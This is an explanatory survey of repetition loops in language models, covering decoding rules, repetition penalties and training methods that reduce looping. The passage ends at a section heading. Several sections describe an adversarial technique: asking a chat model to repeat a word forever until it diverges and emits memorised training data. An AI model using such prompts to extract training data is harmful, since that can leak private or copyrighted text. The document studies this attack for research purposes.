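# Repetition loops and decoding degeneration in language models: what they reveal about failure under adversarial inputs

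## What repetition loops are, and which failures resemble them

A repetition loop occurs when a language model keeps generating the same word, phrase or sentence and does not break out of the pattern on its own. Loops are the most visible form of degeneration, in which generated text becomes repetitive, generic or incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) brought the problem wide attention. In its opening example, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 starts a news story about unicorns in the Andes and then writes the name of a Mexican university over and over. Later chat models looped less, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that severe looping came back with models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

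Discussions of repetition loops often include a second failure. Some chat models, when told to repeat a word forever, do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text, a little of it copied from their training data. This only partly resembles a loop, since the model stops repeating the word instead of getting stuck on it.

### How a model produces text

Language models write one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one, that token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens.

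Each step's output becomes part of the next step's input, so a phrase that has appeared once affects everything after it. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". The second is usually higher, because the context now contains an earlier instance of the phrase. As they add more copies of a sentence, the probability of another copy rises almost continuously until it levels off. They call this self-reinforcement.

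Models also differ in what their developers trained them to do. A base model is trained only to continue text. A chat model is trained further, on instructions and human preferences, to answer as an assistant. Its input is formatted as a dialogue, and it starts writing only after a marker that opens its own turn. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that a user therefore cannot simply give it half a sentence to continue. A reasoning model is trained to write long working before its answer.

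The chat format affects degeneration. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate passages in 6.8% of the text that models generated without this format. The rate ranged from 1.9% for the DeepSeek family to 10.3% for Qwen.

Training also matters. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 700 problems that tend to induce looping, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and counted loops of digits separately from loops of whole statements. Digit loops were about as common in the base version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as in the reasoning version (20.6% and 18.9% of the problems), but statement loops rose from 1.7% in the base version to 10.4% in the reasoning version. Two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on roughly 5 to 7% of the problems, nearly always in digits. These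 rates come from a stress test and are a poor guide to everyday use. Neither commercial model looped at all on the contest mathematics used for comparison.

### Measuring repetition and certainty

Token-level entropy expresses how spread out the next-token probabilities are. For candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the most likely token contributes 0.97 × 0.044 ≈ 0.043 bits to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.066 bits, for a total of about 0.24 bits. If all four tokens have probability 0.25, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, and the total is 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens.

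Duan and colleagues observed that entropy falls abruptly towards zero when a loop begins. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) similarly reports that looping passages had surprisingly low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, on average, under the model. A detector triggered by erratic predictions would therefore miss a loop. But low entropy alone is weak evidence of a loop, since it should also occur when a model completes a famous quotation or counts to a hundred.

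Other measures look only at the text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the commonest measure is the share of n-grams that are duplicates:

repetition = 1 − (number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams)

If each word counts as a token, "the lamp is on the lamp is on the lamp is on" has twelve tokens and nine runs of four. Only four of those runs are different: "the lamp is on", "lamp is on the", "is on the lamp" and "on the lamp is". The score is therefore 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. If the loop continued to a hundred words, it would have 97 runs, still only four of them different, and the score would be about 0.96.

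Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, applied this four-token measure to continuations of Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding their standard model scored 0.442, compared with 0.006 for the human text. Repeated single words are not a sign of trouble, since 49% of words in the same human text had already occurred within the preceding 128 words. Immediate repeats of whole sentences are rare in human text, though. Xu and colleagues put them at 0.02% in a corpus of Wikipedia articles.

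Researchers need a threshold to decide whether a response is looping. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. This test is strict and slow to detect a loop, since a 30-token sentence would have to fill about 600 tokens before it counted. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) instead measures the share of the output that the most dominant n-gram covers. In the lamp sentence that share is 100%, because "the lamp is on" accounts for every word.

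Compression is a rougher measure that doesn't require choosing n. Programs such as gzip replace a string that has occurred before with a short reference to the earlier occurrence, so looping text shrinks a great deal. Papers define the compression ratio in two opposite ways. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) divides the original size by the compressed size, so a high value means much repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) and *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) describe the inverse, so a low value means much repetition. As a baseline, *CurLL* (2025) reports that English Wikipedia text compresses to about 38% of its size, or a ratio of 2.6 in the first convention. Anyone can compute the n-gram and compression measures from the output alone, without access to the model's probabilities.

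### Attention, copying and sinks

Several explanations of these failures refer to parts of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Its central component is the attention head. At each position in the text, a head scores the positions up to that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A model has many layers, each with many heads. A beginning-of-sequence token, which has no content of its own, usually comes before the text to mark its start.

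Induction heads are attention heads that specialise in copying. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which these heads promote "sat on the mat". They also work on random tokens, so they do not depend on remembered phrases. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues disabled heads of this kind in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Induction heads are an obvious possible cause of loops, though a model needs the same copying ability to quote a sentence correctly.

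An attention sink is a position, normally the first token, that receives a very large share of attention despite carrying little information. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so attention has to go somewhere even when the head has nothing useful to gather. The first token is a natural place, according to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), because every later position can attend to it, while it can attend to no other token and so is unaffected by what follows. Sinks appear to help models write fluently, but *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces models' failure to keep repeating a word to this mechanism.

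### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

The invented outputs below are much shorter than real ones, in which a word may recur hundreds of times.

| Outcome | What the user wanted | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted loop | A description of a harbour in winter | "The harbour is quiet. The boats are in. The boats are in. The boats are in. The boats are in…" |
| Obedient repetition | The word "lamp", eight times | "lamp lamp lamp lamp lamp lamp lamp lamp" |
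| Divergence | The word "lamp", without end | "lamp lamp lamp lamp lamp lamp Ferry times change in March, and dogs travel free on…" |
| Regurgitation | A licence for a small program | "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person…", and so on through the MIT licence |

We can tell an unprompted loop from requested repetition only by looking at the request. The eight repetitions of "lamp" contain five four-word sequences, all identical, so they score 0.8 on the n-gram measure even though they are correct. That is well above the 0.56 calculated earlier for a genuine loop.

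A model can also appear to have memorised a text when it is only following an instruction to repeat it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who gives a chatbot the first line of a Harry Potter novel and asks it to repeat the line. The reply matches the book exactly, but it isn't evidence that the model had memorised anything, because the words were in the prompt.

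Divergence occurs when a model asked to repeat something does so correctly for a time, then abandons the task. The text that follows is not necessarily copied from training data. When Nasr and colleagues made ChatGPT diverge by having it repeat the word "poem", the later text was often nonsensical, and only a small fraction was copied verbatim.

Calling an output regurgitated means claiming that it came from the training data, so the test has to rule out coincidental matches. The usual minimum is 50 consecutive matching tokens, roughly 37 English words. Nasr and colleagues chose this threshold by checking news articles written after the training data had been collected. Excluding direct quotations, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. They also required the matching string to have high entropy (here a property of the string, not of the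 model's predictions), so that runs of blank space or lists of numbers would not count as leaked data.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) uses "extraction" for cases where a user deliberately causes a model to produce a near-exact copy of training data, and "regurgitation" for cases where the model produces one, whatever the user intended. "Memorisation" means that such a copy can be recovered from the model at all.

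Models can regurgitate training data without looping or diverging, and without anyone trying to make them do it. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chat models ordinary writing tasks and found that 8 to 15% of the output belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appear online. This is a far looser test than 50 tokens, which come to 150 to 200 characters, and many of the matching strings are stock phrases. About 2.5% of responses contained a match of 100 characters, so the share that would pass the 50-token test is smaller still, but not zero.

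Loops also occur without a request to repeat and without any copied text. A model can, however, loop on copied text by emitting the same memorised passage again and again. Nasr and colleagues considered this possibility because it would inflate their counts of leaked text, and concluded that it was not common in the models they examined.

Self-reinforcement alone does not explain divergence. If every repeat makes the next more probable, a model that has written "lamp" three hundred times should be less likely to stop than one that has written it only a few times. The experiments do not strictly contradict each other, since Xu and colleagues repeated whole sentences up to 100 times in a model trained on Wikipedia articles, while the ChatGPT runs repeated single words several hundred times in a much larger chat model.

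### Adversarial inputs, and two questions

An input is adversarial here if someone chooses it to produce one of these states, to make a model leak data, or to waste computation by keeping the model writing. Aerni and colleagues define the opposite, a benign prompt, as one that serves a realistic task and that nobody designed to extract training data. The difference is the sender's purpose. A long division problem can send a model into a loop whether a pupil or an attacker submits it, so evidence from ordinary use is relevant to attacks too.

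*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) sorts explanations of loops into two families. Some attribute loops to repetitive training text, and others to the trained network, particularly its copying circuits. The experiments that best establish a cause trained their own models, so each covers only a few models and one training recipe. Nobody has settled the question by applying the same measurement to many independently trained models. The two kinds of explanation may be compatible, since the data shape the circuits. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a study of models that transcribe documents, holds that degeneration has no single root cause. If that is right, showing that one mechanism produces loops in one model does not show that it produces them in another, let alone that it produces divergence.

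To rely on signs of degeneration, a runtime monitor, a program that watches a model as it runs and raises an alarm or stops it, would have to distinguish a fault from repetition the user requested, and do so before the damage occurs. Early warning may be possible for loops. In the reasoning models that Duan and colleagues studied, sentences began to restate the same content in different words before any verbatim repetition began. Divergence is harder to catch early because the repetition comes first and is what the user asked for. A monitor that measures only repetition would react during the harmless part, and its score would fall just as copied text might begin to appear.

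## Experiments on decoding: how the choice of the next token affects repetition

The decoding rule is easier to test than any other possible cause of loops, because researchers can change it without retraining the model. If the same model loops under one rule but not another, the rule must be contributing. Researchers have run this comparison since 2019 and found very large differences between rules.

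### How the rules work

At each step a model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Temperature, T, divides every logit before that happens:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2, the probabilities flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

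Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose a sentence can begin with "The" (0.6) or "A" (0.4), the best word after "The" has probability 0.5, and the best word after "A" has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "The" and produces a two-word text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The text that begins with "A" is more probable, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and beam search would find it. At each step, beam search extends several partial texts by every possible token and keeps only the most probable results. The number it keeps is the beam width, and a width of one is equivalent to greedy decoding.

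Pure sampling draws from the whole distribution at T = 1. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2, the first two tokens in the example get 0.73 and 0.27. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The set shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and can grow to a thousand tokens when the probability is spread out. With p = 0.8, the example keeps two tokens at T = 1, because the first token's probability is only 0.67. At T = 0.5 the first token has a probability of 0.87, so it is the only one kept and sampling always picks it.

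### The most probable text is not the most human

Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling and compared it with the other rules on GPT-2 Large, a base model with about 760 million parameters. They gave the model the openings of web documents that it had not seen in training and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens under each rule. A continuation counted as repetitive if it ended with three or more consecutive copies of a phrase at least two tokens long. They also measured perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

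| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive continuations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Top-k, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 |
| Sampling, T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28 |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 |

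Nearly three quarters of the greedy continuations ended in a loop. Wider beams produced shorter texts, which had less room to repeat, so beam search looks better than it is. Even top-k sampling with a temperature of 0.7, common practice at the time, produced loops about thirty times as often as human writers do.

Pure sampling almost never looped, but its text was far less predictable than human writing and often made no sense. One sample about stranded whales included an invented animal called the "umidauda". Tens of thousands of tokens are each improbable, but their combined probability is high enough that the sampler picks one fairly often, and the model then has to continue from it. Nucleus sampling excludes these tokens. It scored highest on a measure that combined human ratings with the model's probabilities, at 0.97, slightly ahead of top-k sampling with k = 640, at 0.94.

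Holtzman and colleagues found that the model gave human continuations a much lower probability per token than the text beam search produced. This ruled out the possibility that beam search had simply failed to find better text that the model rated even higher, since a better search would have moved further away from human writing. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so good prose regularly departs from the most likely next word. They doubted that larger models trained on the same word-by-word objective would solve the problem.

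Later models partly support this conjecture. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, report that recent frontier chat models largely need no protection against repetition, even under greedy decoding. Those models had further training beyond next-word prediction, so they are not a clean test of the conjecture. But they do show that the 74% figure, which comes from a 2019 base model, does not apply to greedy decoding in general.

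### Measuring self-reinforcement without a decoding rule

Xu and colleagues separated the model's probabilities from the effect of the decoding rule by measuring them on fixed text instead of generating any. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each one in the context and recorded the probability that a 750-million-parameter model gave to every token of the next copy. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Random strings showed this self-reinforcement too, so the effect cannot depend on the sentence making sense.

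When sentences were repeated, those that were more probable to begin with rose faster in probability and ended higher. This explains why greedy decoding repeats so much: it writes probable sentences, which are the most prone to self-reinforcement, and then always picks the most likely next token. Sampling tends to write less probable sentences and sometimes picks a less likely token. Under greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-token runs in this model's output were duplicates, compared with 1.4% under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and 1.1% in human text.

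*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) examined how hard it is to leave a loop that has already begun by measuring the gap in logits between the looping token and its highest-scoring alternative in two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. The gap was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second for 71 of 73 loops, and it typically levelled off at around 4. At low temperatures, the chance of escape in each cycle is close to exp(−gap/T), where T is the temperature. For a gap of 4, this gives about 1 in 3,000 at T = 0.5 and 1 in 55 at T = 1, although the formula is only approximate at the higher temperature. Raising the temperature ended the loops but eventually made the text incoherent.

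### Penalties and the damage they do

A program can also lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text, instead of adding randomness. The most common version, usually called the repetition penalty, applies to every token that has already appeared. It divides the token's logit by a constant θ if the logit is positive and multiplies it by θ if it is negative. In the earlier example, θ = 1.3 lowers a logit of 2 to 1.54 and the token's probability from 0.67 to 0.56.

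Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out a flaw in this rule. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. But the penalty reduces 12 to 9.23, which puts the most likely token below the other two and lowers its probability to 0.11. Models differ widely in where their logits lie, so the same setting can be mild for one model and drastic for another. When Hollows shifted all the logits of five models up or down by 5, which should change nothing, between 58% and 96% of the greedily chosen tokens differed at θ = 1.3.

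The damage is worst where correct output has to repeat itself. JSON, a common data format, uses the same braces, commas and quotation marks repeatedly. At θ = 1.3, the share of valid JSON from a 7-billion-parameter coding model fell from 97% to 23%. At θ = 1.1, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally, JSON was almost unharmed, but the same model's score on the HumanEval programming test fell from 0.59 to 0.47. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) makes the same objection, noting that code often needs "=", "(" and "[".

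Two other penalties subtract from the logit and so avoid the shifting problem. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once a token has appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each appearance. The frequency penalty seems better suited to loops because it keeps growing, but in long reasoning it also keeps growing for common words. Ginart and colleagues show the reasoning model QwQ-32B repeating one token until the penalty became too large, then switching to another token and repeating that.

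A service that applies a frequency penalty could also make a model diverge from a repetition task through decoding alone. If a user asks for "lamp" without end, the penalty lowers the word's score with each repetition and can eventually outweigh the model's preference for continuing. The text that follows would still depend on the model.

N-gram blocking is stricter because it forbids any token that would complete a run of n tokens already in the text. With n = 4 and one token per word, an article could mention "the Bank of England" only once, and a table could not contain two identical rows. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested blocking on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Blocking lowered the model's score by nearly one point on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat quality, and by at least ten percentage points on both the MMLU knowledge test and GSM8K, a set of school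 mathematics problems.

Contrastive search, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2022, penalizes both exact repeats and tokens close in meaning to earlier ones. It takes the few most probable candidates and subtracts from each one's probability a penalty based on how closely its internal representation resembles that of any earlier token. The same rule should also penalize the rows of a table or list, which are meant to resemble each other.

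Weidmann and colleagues evaluate a more selective penalty called DRY, which several popular programs for running open models already include. DRY searches for an earlier passage that matches the end of the current text, and penalises only the token that would extend the match. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match, from 0.8 for two tokens to about 70 for ten at the usual settings. Across three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY cut the share of steps that extended a match of four or more tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%.

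They also found that DRY left Llama-3-70B-Instruct's GSM8K score intact. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, instead found that DRY lowered accuracy on GSM8K and a harder mathematics set by 2.5 to 14.2 points. The two studies used different models, so both results may be right. Still, mathematical derivations constantly reuse expressions, so DRY may not be safe to leave on by default.

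DRY protects formatting by not matching across line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Chen and Wang showed that if a loop contains one of these marks every few tokens, matches stay short and the penalty stays small. In their tests, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had at most seven tokens between marks. They fixed this by counting how many times the same continuation had already occurred. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five models, adding this count to DRY reduced the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to none. Using the count without DRY's original penalty left one such loop and kept mathematical accuracy at its normal level.

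The penalty of Ginart and colleagues builds on the compression measure described in the previous section. It lowers the score of tokens that a compression program could encode in few bits because they continue an earlier passage. Ginart and colleagues report that open reasoning models could then use greedy decoding without loops or loss of ability, whereas the standard penalties left loops in some cases in 4% or more of outputs. They expect their penalty to do worse when a user asks for the letter "a" a hundred times. Chen and Wang found that DRY reduced the completion rate on requests for exact repetition from above 90% to about 10%. A penalty acts on the text alone, so it suppresses repetition that the user wants as well as repetition that indicates a fault.

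### Two recent methods

*DTS* (Xu, Lou and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) introduces decoding tree sketching, a method for reasoning models that tries several continuations in parallel instead of penalising repetition. It usually samples one token as normal, but when a few tokens are strong candidates for the next position, it starts a separate branch for each of the top three, with up to 48 branches running at once. The simpler version returns whichever branch finishes first.

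The experiments covered four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The repetition rate fell on average from 17.45% to 2.67% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 9.26% to 1.00% for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the other two, it fell from 3.08% and 4.83% to zero.

An output counts as repetition if the model used up its token budget, so an answer that is merely long can count too. The method mostly discards loops instead of preventing them, because when dozens of branches are running, the output loops only if none of them finishes. The repetition test compared the method with a single ordinary attempt, so it cannot show whether branching at well-chosen points works better than starting the same number of independent attempts and stopping at the first to finish.

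The Bayesian repetition penalty, from July 2026, treats excessive repetition as a statistical anomaly. Fan, Ma and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty*, compare how often a token has occurred with how often it occurs in ordinary text. If m of the last n tokens were the token in question and its normal frequency is p, they define

f(m) = p(n + 1 − m) ÷ [p(n + 1 − m) + (m + 1)(1 − p)]

and multiply the token's probability by R = f(m) ÷ f(np), where np is the expected count. A word that normally makes up 1% of text should occur once in 100 tokens. If it has occurred ten times, f(10) is about 0.077 and f(1) about 0.336, so R is 0.23 and the word loses more than three quarters of its probability. If it has occurred exactly once, R is 1 and nothing changes.

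Fan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Wikipedia text until its output settled into near-fixed templates. They then trained it for another 3,000 steps, collecting the corrections from those steps into a fixed adjustment for each token in the vocabulary. At generation time, the model used this stored adjustment instead of counting tokens in the text it was writing. The share of repeated two-token runs was 0.073 without the correction, 0.0365 when the correction applied only to statistically unusual tokens, and zero when it applied to all tokens.

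These numbers come from four prompts and one random seed. A score of zero isn't clearly good either, because ordinary English of that length will usually repeat a pair of words such as "of the". All the reported measures concern repetition or variety, so they can't support the paper's claim that the method preserves quality. The method is an interesting way to repair a damaged model, but the results are weak evidence about loops in undamaged models.

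### Is looping only a decoding fault?

With the same GPT-2 weights, 74% of continuations looped under greedy decoding and 0.36% under nucleus sampling. Chen and Wang explain why some decoding rules make loops inescapable. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only one token whenever that token's probability reaches 0.9, and self-reinforcement can push every token in a loop past this threshold. Even if the model still gives a 5% probability to tokens that would end the loop, the sampler can't select them.

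One experiment tested eleven open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences and short pieces of structured text repeated up to 200 times. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, had no available token that could break the repetition during the final ten repetitions. Under pure sampling, every passage still had such a token. Lowering the temperature before nucleus sampling makes it easier to get stuck. At T = 0.7, the repeated token needs a probability of only about 0.82 before temperature scaling to exclude all alternatives.

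Even when a model can sample a token that would end a loop, however, that token may be too improbable to make much difference. Chen and Wang asked two models for 360 structured outputs each, such as JSON, tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At the developers' recommended settings, 59 outputs from Qwen3-4B and 54 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until they reached the limit. When Chen and Wang kept the temperature at 0.6 but stopped cutting off improbable tokens, so that escape was always possible, 53 and 40 outputs still looped to the limit. Pure sampling at T = 1 reduced the counts to 24 and 0, but the share of Llama's outputs with at least 90% of the requested items fell from 52.8% to 23.1%.

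Decoding alone can't explain repetition. Xu and colleagues found self-reinforcement without using any decoding rule, so the rising probabilities come from the model. Models also behave differently under the same rule. Frontier chat models can mostly use greedy decoding safely, while Ginart and colleagues note that the open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid loops. Decoding often determines whether a loop starts and how long it lasts, but the rise in probability from the third copy of a sentence to the fourth must come from training or the network's design.

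## Experiments on training: objectives, repeated data and reasoning models

To find out how training contributes to loops, researchers change one part of it, such as the loss function or the text, keep the rest fixed, and measure how much the resulting model repeats. Comparing finished models cannot isolate a cause, because models from different developers also differ in their tokenisers, optimisers and data order. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* acknowledges that an observational comparison like its own cannot refute the findings of a training intervention. But training is expensive, and most of the models in these experiments had fewer than a billion parameters, so the experiments can show what is able to cause loops but are weaker evidence of what causes them in a large commercial model.

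### What maximum-likelihood training leaves out

Developers train base models by maximum likelihood. At each position in a human text, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.61 when p = 0.01. The loss depends only on the correct token's probability, so it is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on a pointless repeat or on any other wrong token.

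During training, the context is also always human writing. During generation, the model continues its own text, and one odd choice can lead to contexts that training never covered. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) calls this mismatch exposure bias. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst case for a model that learns to imitate another's texts, in which the gap between the two grows with the square of the length. Loops are an obvious candidate for such a failure, because human text contains so few repeated sentences that maximum likelihood gives a model very little information about what should follow them.

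Welleck and colleagues argued in 2019 that the likelihood objective was a primary cause of degeneration. They also objected that it fits the whole probability distribution, while greedy decoding uses only the most likely word at each step. Their standard model's top prediction repeated one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words humans had written. The model was predicting from human text, so its own earlier mistakes can't explain the difference.

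But part of that gap would exist even in a perfect model. If "the" has a probability of 0.3 at some position and hundreds of rarer words share the rest, "the" is the correct top prediction every time, although people write something else 70% of the time. A list of top predictions therefore contains too many common words, which are usually repeats. So Welleck and colleagues had to change the training objective to show that it matters.

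### Unlikelihood training

Their method, unlikelihood training, keeps the usual loss and adds a penalty for a set C of unwanted tokens:

−Σ log(1 − p(c | context)), summed over every c in C

If the model gives an unwanted token a probability of 0.1, the penalty is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105. At 0.9 it is −log 0.1 ≈ 2.303, about 22 times as much. The slope of the penalty, 1/(1 − p), also rises from 1.1 to 10. The penalty therefore has little effect on a weak tendency to repeat and a strong effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token, as it is deep in a loop.

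In the token-level version, C contains every word that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. This is crude, since it penalises "the" at nearly every position where "the" doesn't come next. It also still trains the model on contexts written by humans. The sequence-level version addresses exposure bias by training the model on its own text. The model greedily continues a 50-word opening for 100 words, and the loss penalises each word that belongs to a repeated run. Welleck and colleagues applied the sequence-level version for only 1,500 updates to models they had already trained, and half of those updates used the original loss.

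The model was a 16-layer transformer that learned from Wikipedia articles. The middle columns give the percentage of four-word runs that were duplicates.

| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2 | 52.3 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3 | 33.6 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7 | 1.9 | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8 | 1.3 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |

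Sequence-level training reduced repetition more than token-level training did, without raising perplexity. The paper's headline figure, a 97% reduction in repetition, compares beam search after training with greedy decoding before it. With the same decoding method before and after, training with both losses cut repetition by 87% for greedy decoding and 98% for beam search. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting text to the standard model's in 82% of comparisons. When the standard model used nucleus sampling, they preferred the trained model's text in only 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant, though a smaller group of language researchers preferred it in 83%.

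Later tests found larger drawbacks to unlikelihood training. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022) applied both losses to the smallest GPT-2. Greedy repetition fell from 62.1% to 8.0%, but perplexity rose from 24.32 to 28.57. Xu and colleagues found that text from a model trained with both losses was usually irrelevant to its opening. Self-reinforcement also persisted, as the probability of a sentence still rose almost without interruption when they repeated it. Unlikelihood training made the model less likely to enter a loop but did not remove the effect that keeps it there.

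### Contrastive training and DITTO

Su and colleagues blamed a different property of the trained network. A transformer represents each token in a text as a long list of numbers, a vector, and in the smallest GPT-2 the vectors within a sentence were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They suggested that such crowding leads the model to produce the same tokens at different steps. Their contrastive loss pushes the vectors of different tokens apart. For each pair with similarity s, it adds

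max(0, ρ − 1 + s)

where ρ sets how much separation the loss demands. If ρ is 0.5, a pair with a similarity of 0.95 adds 0.45 and a pair with a similarity of 0.3 adds nothing.

Contrastive training lowered perplexity slightly, from 24.32 to 23.82, but hardly affected loops: under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate four-token runs fell only from 62.1% to 60.2%. It greatly reduced repetition only when combined with contrastive search, a decoding rule that penalises candidates resembling earlier tokens. Together they brought repetition down to 0.31%, close to the 0.28% in human text, while contrastive search on the ordinary model left it at 32.4%. Contrastive training spreads out the token vectors, which made the decoding penalty more effective because candidates were easier to distinguish.

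*Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su and Collier, 2022), a later paper by the same first author, weakened the original explanation that crowded vectors cause loops. Su and Collier measured crowding in 38 models and found it only in the small and medium versions of GPT-2. GPT-2 Large doesn't have crowded vectors but still loops. Its text scored 5.4% for diversity with greedy decoding and 93.6% with nucleus sampling. The score is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-token runs that were not duplicates. Crowded vectors therefore can't be necessary for loops, though they may contribute to them in the smaller models.

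The third method, DITTO, targets self-reinforcement directly. Xu and colleagues took a sentence from the training text, repeated it until it filled the model's input, and trained the model to give each copy a lower probability than the last. If a token had probability q in the previous copy and has probability p in the current one, the loss is

−log(1 − |p − λq|)

with λ = 0.5 in their main experiment. If q was 0.8, the target is 0.4. A model that gives the token 0.9 pays −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and one that gives it 0.4 pays nothing. Half of the updates used these artificial loops and half used ordinary text, so that the model would still learn to repeat names and set phrases.

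With greedy decoding, repetition of four-word runs halved, from 44.2% to 22.0%, and the share of repeated sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%. Perplexity improved from 25.68 to 24.33. When Xu and colleagues then fed the model repeated sentences, the probability of another copy dropped quickly instead of rising. So training can reverse self-reinforcement, at least for whole sentences, without necessarily damaging the model. But 22% is still far above the 1.1% for human text in the same test, which suggests that much repetition of shorter phrases has another source.

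The tests covered Wikipedia continuations and news summaries, where repeated sentences are undesirable. In a chat model, the same training might act like a frequency penalty and make the model stop too soon when a user asks it to repeat something.

### Repetition in the training text

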